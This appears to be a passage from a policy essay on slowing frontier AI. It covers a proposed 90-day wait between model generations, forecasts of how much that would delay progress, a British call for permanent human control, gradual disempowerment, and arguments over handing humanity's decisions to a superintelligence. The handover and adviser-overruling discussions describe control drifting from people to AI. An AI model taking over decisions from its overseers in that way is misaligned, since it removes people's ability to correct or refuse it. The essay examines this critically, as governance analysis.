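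Anthropic agreed to try a voluntary 14-day wait. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also delayed a training run.

Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed the last of these claims.

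### What four generations a year would allow

A 90-day wait would have a precise effect on the feedback loop. Even if training took no time at all, a year has room for only about four waits of 90 days, or six of 60 days. If training also took 90 days, there would be about two generations a year. The table shows how much capability would rise in a year, measured in effective compute:

| Gain per generation | 60-day wait, instant training | 90-day wait, instant training | 90-day wait, 90 days of training |
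|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 3-fold | 2.1-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 1.5-fold | 11-fold | 5-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 2-fold | 64-fold | 16-fold | 4-fold |
| 3-fold | 729-fold | 81-fold | 9-fold |

Four generations a year would match the tenfold annual growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues estimate for recent years if each generation increased effective compute about 1.8-fold. If each generation doubled it, growth would exceed tenfold a year even with a 90-day wait.

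The wait rules out a mathematical singularity, because each generation would take at least 90 days, but growth could still be faster than exponential. If a year's four generations brought gains of 2-fold, 4-fold, 8-fold and 16-fold, the total gain would be 1,024-fold. If the gains kept doubling, the second year would bring a further 67 million-fold increase.

The rule's effect depends largely on what counts as a "significantly" more capable model. If the rule applied only to improvements of at least 20%, a company could improve its research model by 15% a week without triggering a wait, and the model would be about six times as capable after 13 weeks. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each version with the last one that had completed its wait. They would also have to count improvements to the software around a model, which companies can change without training a new one.

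### Criticism that the wait is too short, or a burden

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomes the waiting period but considers it too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how far it would delay two milestones, if companies applied it from January 2027 to every improvement:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
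|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians from a model with very uncertain results. The delays are short partly because people can continue research with older models during a wait. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay matters even less, postponing dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continued. He thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect.

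Lifland believes that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind.

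His estimates weaken one objection to Amodei's plan. If a long series of waits postpones the automation of research by only about two months, it also uses up only about two months of a country's lead. However, a delay that short achieves little. A delay of several years would be much more useful for safety, but would be hard to sustain unless rivals accepted it too.

Lifland and Amodei also disagree about what governments should limit. Amodei would block models that reach certain capabilities without a matching improvement in safety and security. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap does not require anyone to prove that a superhuman model is safe, which is useful while people can't reliably judge such proofs. The cap might become less effective as algorithms improve, because the same computers can then do more research.

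Others think the plan goes too far. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would benefit established companies. The companies' motive does not show whether the rules would work, but expensive compliance could exclude smaller competitors. Mowshowitz raises a different concern, that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence by trying to stay ahead while it sets an example on safety.

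Any limit on the use of AI inside companies also depends on outside checks, which the public may be unable to verify, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment of its research showed. Embedded evaluators could at least see whether a company was using a new model before the waiting period ended, but without a law, the company could abandon the waiting period. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for dropping earlier unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, and that Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

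### Burnham's call for lasting human control

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) that AI might soon start to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

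Amodei's proposal gives companies a specific rule about one part of the research process, while Burnham's sets a goal for the whole process and has no end date. Companies could observe every 90-day wait and still end up with a system that nobody controls. A government could also declare that humans are in control because an official approves each new model, even if the official cannot understand it. To enforce Burnham's principle, governments would have to specify what control requires, such as the ability to shut a system down and to reverse what it has done.

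Burnham has also faced pressure to act sooner at home. A parliamentary committee called for a British AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Negotiation might produce rules that cover several countries, but if it takes two years, companies could develop eight generations of AI before the rules take effect, even with a 90-day wait between generations.

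Amodei praises the White House for a smaller step, starting to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help contain an accident, but it would not slow development.

### How people could lose influence without an AI takeover

Even obedient AI could leave people with little power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture spreads through people who choose what to read and repeat. If AI can fill more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to human needs.

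People could lose influence without any AI rebelling. A company that kept expensive staff might lose business to one that replaced them with AI, and a government that insisted on human officials might fall behind a rival. Each decision to replace people could seem reasonable to the person making it. The losses of influence could also reinforce one another, because whoever gained economic power could use it to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that earn most of their revenue from oil and therefore depend less on their citizens' taxes.

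People could lose bargaining power without becoming much poorer. Suppose wages make up 60 of an economy's 100 units of output. AI then raises output tenfold, while the share going to wages falls to 5%. Total wages fall only from 60 to 50 units, but 95% of income now comes from other sources. A strike that would once have shut down most of the economy would hardly affect it.

People might still own the machines, vote, and tax the companies that run them. Aligned AI could also warn its users that they were losing influence and help them organise. This is the best reason to doubt that gradual disempowerment is inevitable. But advice does not remove competitive pressure, since someone who knows everybody would be better off slowing down may still lose by slowing down alone. Property and votes protect people only while governments respect them, which oil-rich states with weak democracies have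 often failed to do.

This is less urgent than the risk of a sudden takeover because AI is being adopted slowly. It may be no less serious, because people might not notice any particular moment to object.

### Which decisions can wait for superintelligence

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the all-or-nothing view that humanity either fails at alignment and permanently loses power, or succeeds and lets AI solve its other problems. On that view, it might seem best to make superintelligence safe and leave everything else until later, if aligned superintelligence would be much better than people at solving problems.

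They accept that some problems can wait. For example, people do not need to decide now how to run settlements around distant stars if nobody can reach those stars until long after superintelligent advice is available and no earlier decision limits the options. But other problems may not be able to wait, for either of two reasons.

Moderately advanced AI could help someone design a biological weapon or seize control of a state before anyone had built a superintelligence that could help prevent it. MacAskill and Moorhouse stress the risk that people could use AI to take over, as well as the risk that AI itself might do so. Perfect alignment would make the first risk worse if the system obeyed only a dictator.

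The opportunity to solve the governance problem may also end early. Countries might agree to share resources in space while none of them knows who will get there first, but a country with a decisive lead has less reason to share. It may also be easier to establish rights for digital beings before an industry depends on owning them. Superintelligence could later explain what a fair agreement would have looked like, but the people who had benefited from the lack of an agreement could ignore the advice.

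People can also influence how soon they get good advice. They could develop AI tools for forecasting, negotiation or fact-checking before more dangerous systems, and governments could learn to use them. A waiting period would achieve little unless institutions used it to make these preparations instead of waiting for guidance from the next model.

### Teslo's objection to a handover

Some people would eventually leave the largest decisions to AI even if they did not have to. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a view common among AI developers in San Francisco, in which humanity survives but lets a benevolent superintelligence direct its future. Teslo distinguishes this "handover" from the belief that machines should replace people. One developer at a large AI company called it "not my preferred outcome" but saw no other option once superintelligence exists, and thought it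 much better than everyone dying.

Teslo finds even this hopeful future troubling. People might be comfortable, but they would no longer decide civilisation's direction, and it is unclear what democracy would mean or when most of humanity would have consented. AI would also do nearly all the work, so people might stop being useful to one another. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks, and a few conversations can't show how many people there hold this view, but the objection doesn't depend on how many do.

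Scott Alexander, the blogger who opposes a permanent ban on superintelligence, has defended handing control to a superintelligence. He discusses several versions, and Teslo thinks he prefers one called "God". If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he writes, "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". This makes sense if the AI is wiser than people and entirely benevolent, because overruling it would usually make things worse. But Teslo asks how people could ever establish that it was benevolent, and they might have no second chance if they were wrong.

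Even a handover that turned out well would also violate Burnham's principle that humans must always keep control. Some supporters of a slowdown are still open to one. Lifland's preferred international deal comes from *AI 2040*, which Teslo considers the most concrete account of a handover. A person can therefore want strict human control while AI is untrustworthy and be willing to give up that control later.

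People could try to keep the final say and use superintelligence only as an adviser. Suppose the adviser answers 99% of yes-or-no questions correctly, people answer 80% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the adviser is right about 96% of the time. A government that often overruled it would perform worse than one that rarely did, so officials might gradually stop overruling it, and control could pass to the adviser without anyone voting for it.

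That calculation assumes every question has a right answer that does not depend on what people want. An adviser might know far better than any official how to halve unemployment or build a city on Mars. But whether people should want one is partly for them to decide, and they could keep such choices for themselves while leaving the engineering to machines. Their choices would matter only if they could also refuse the adviser's plan, switch to another adviser, or change their minds after the work began.
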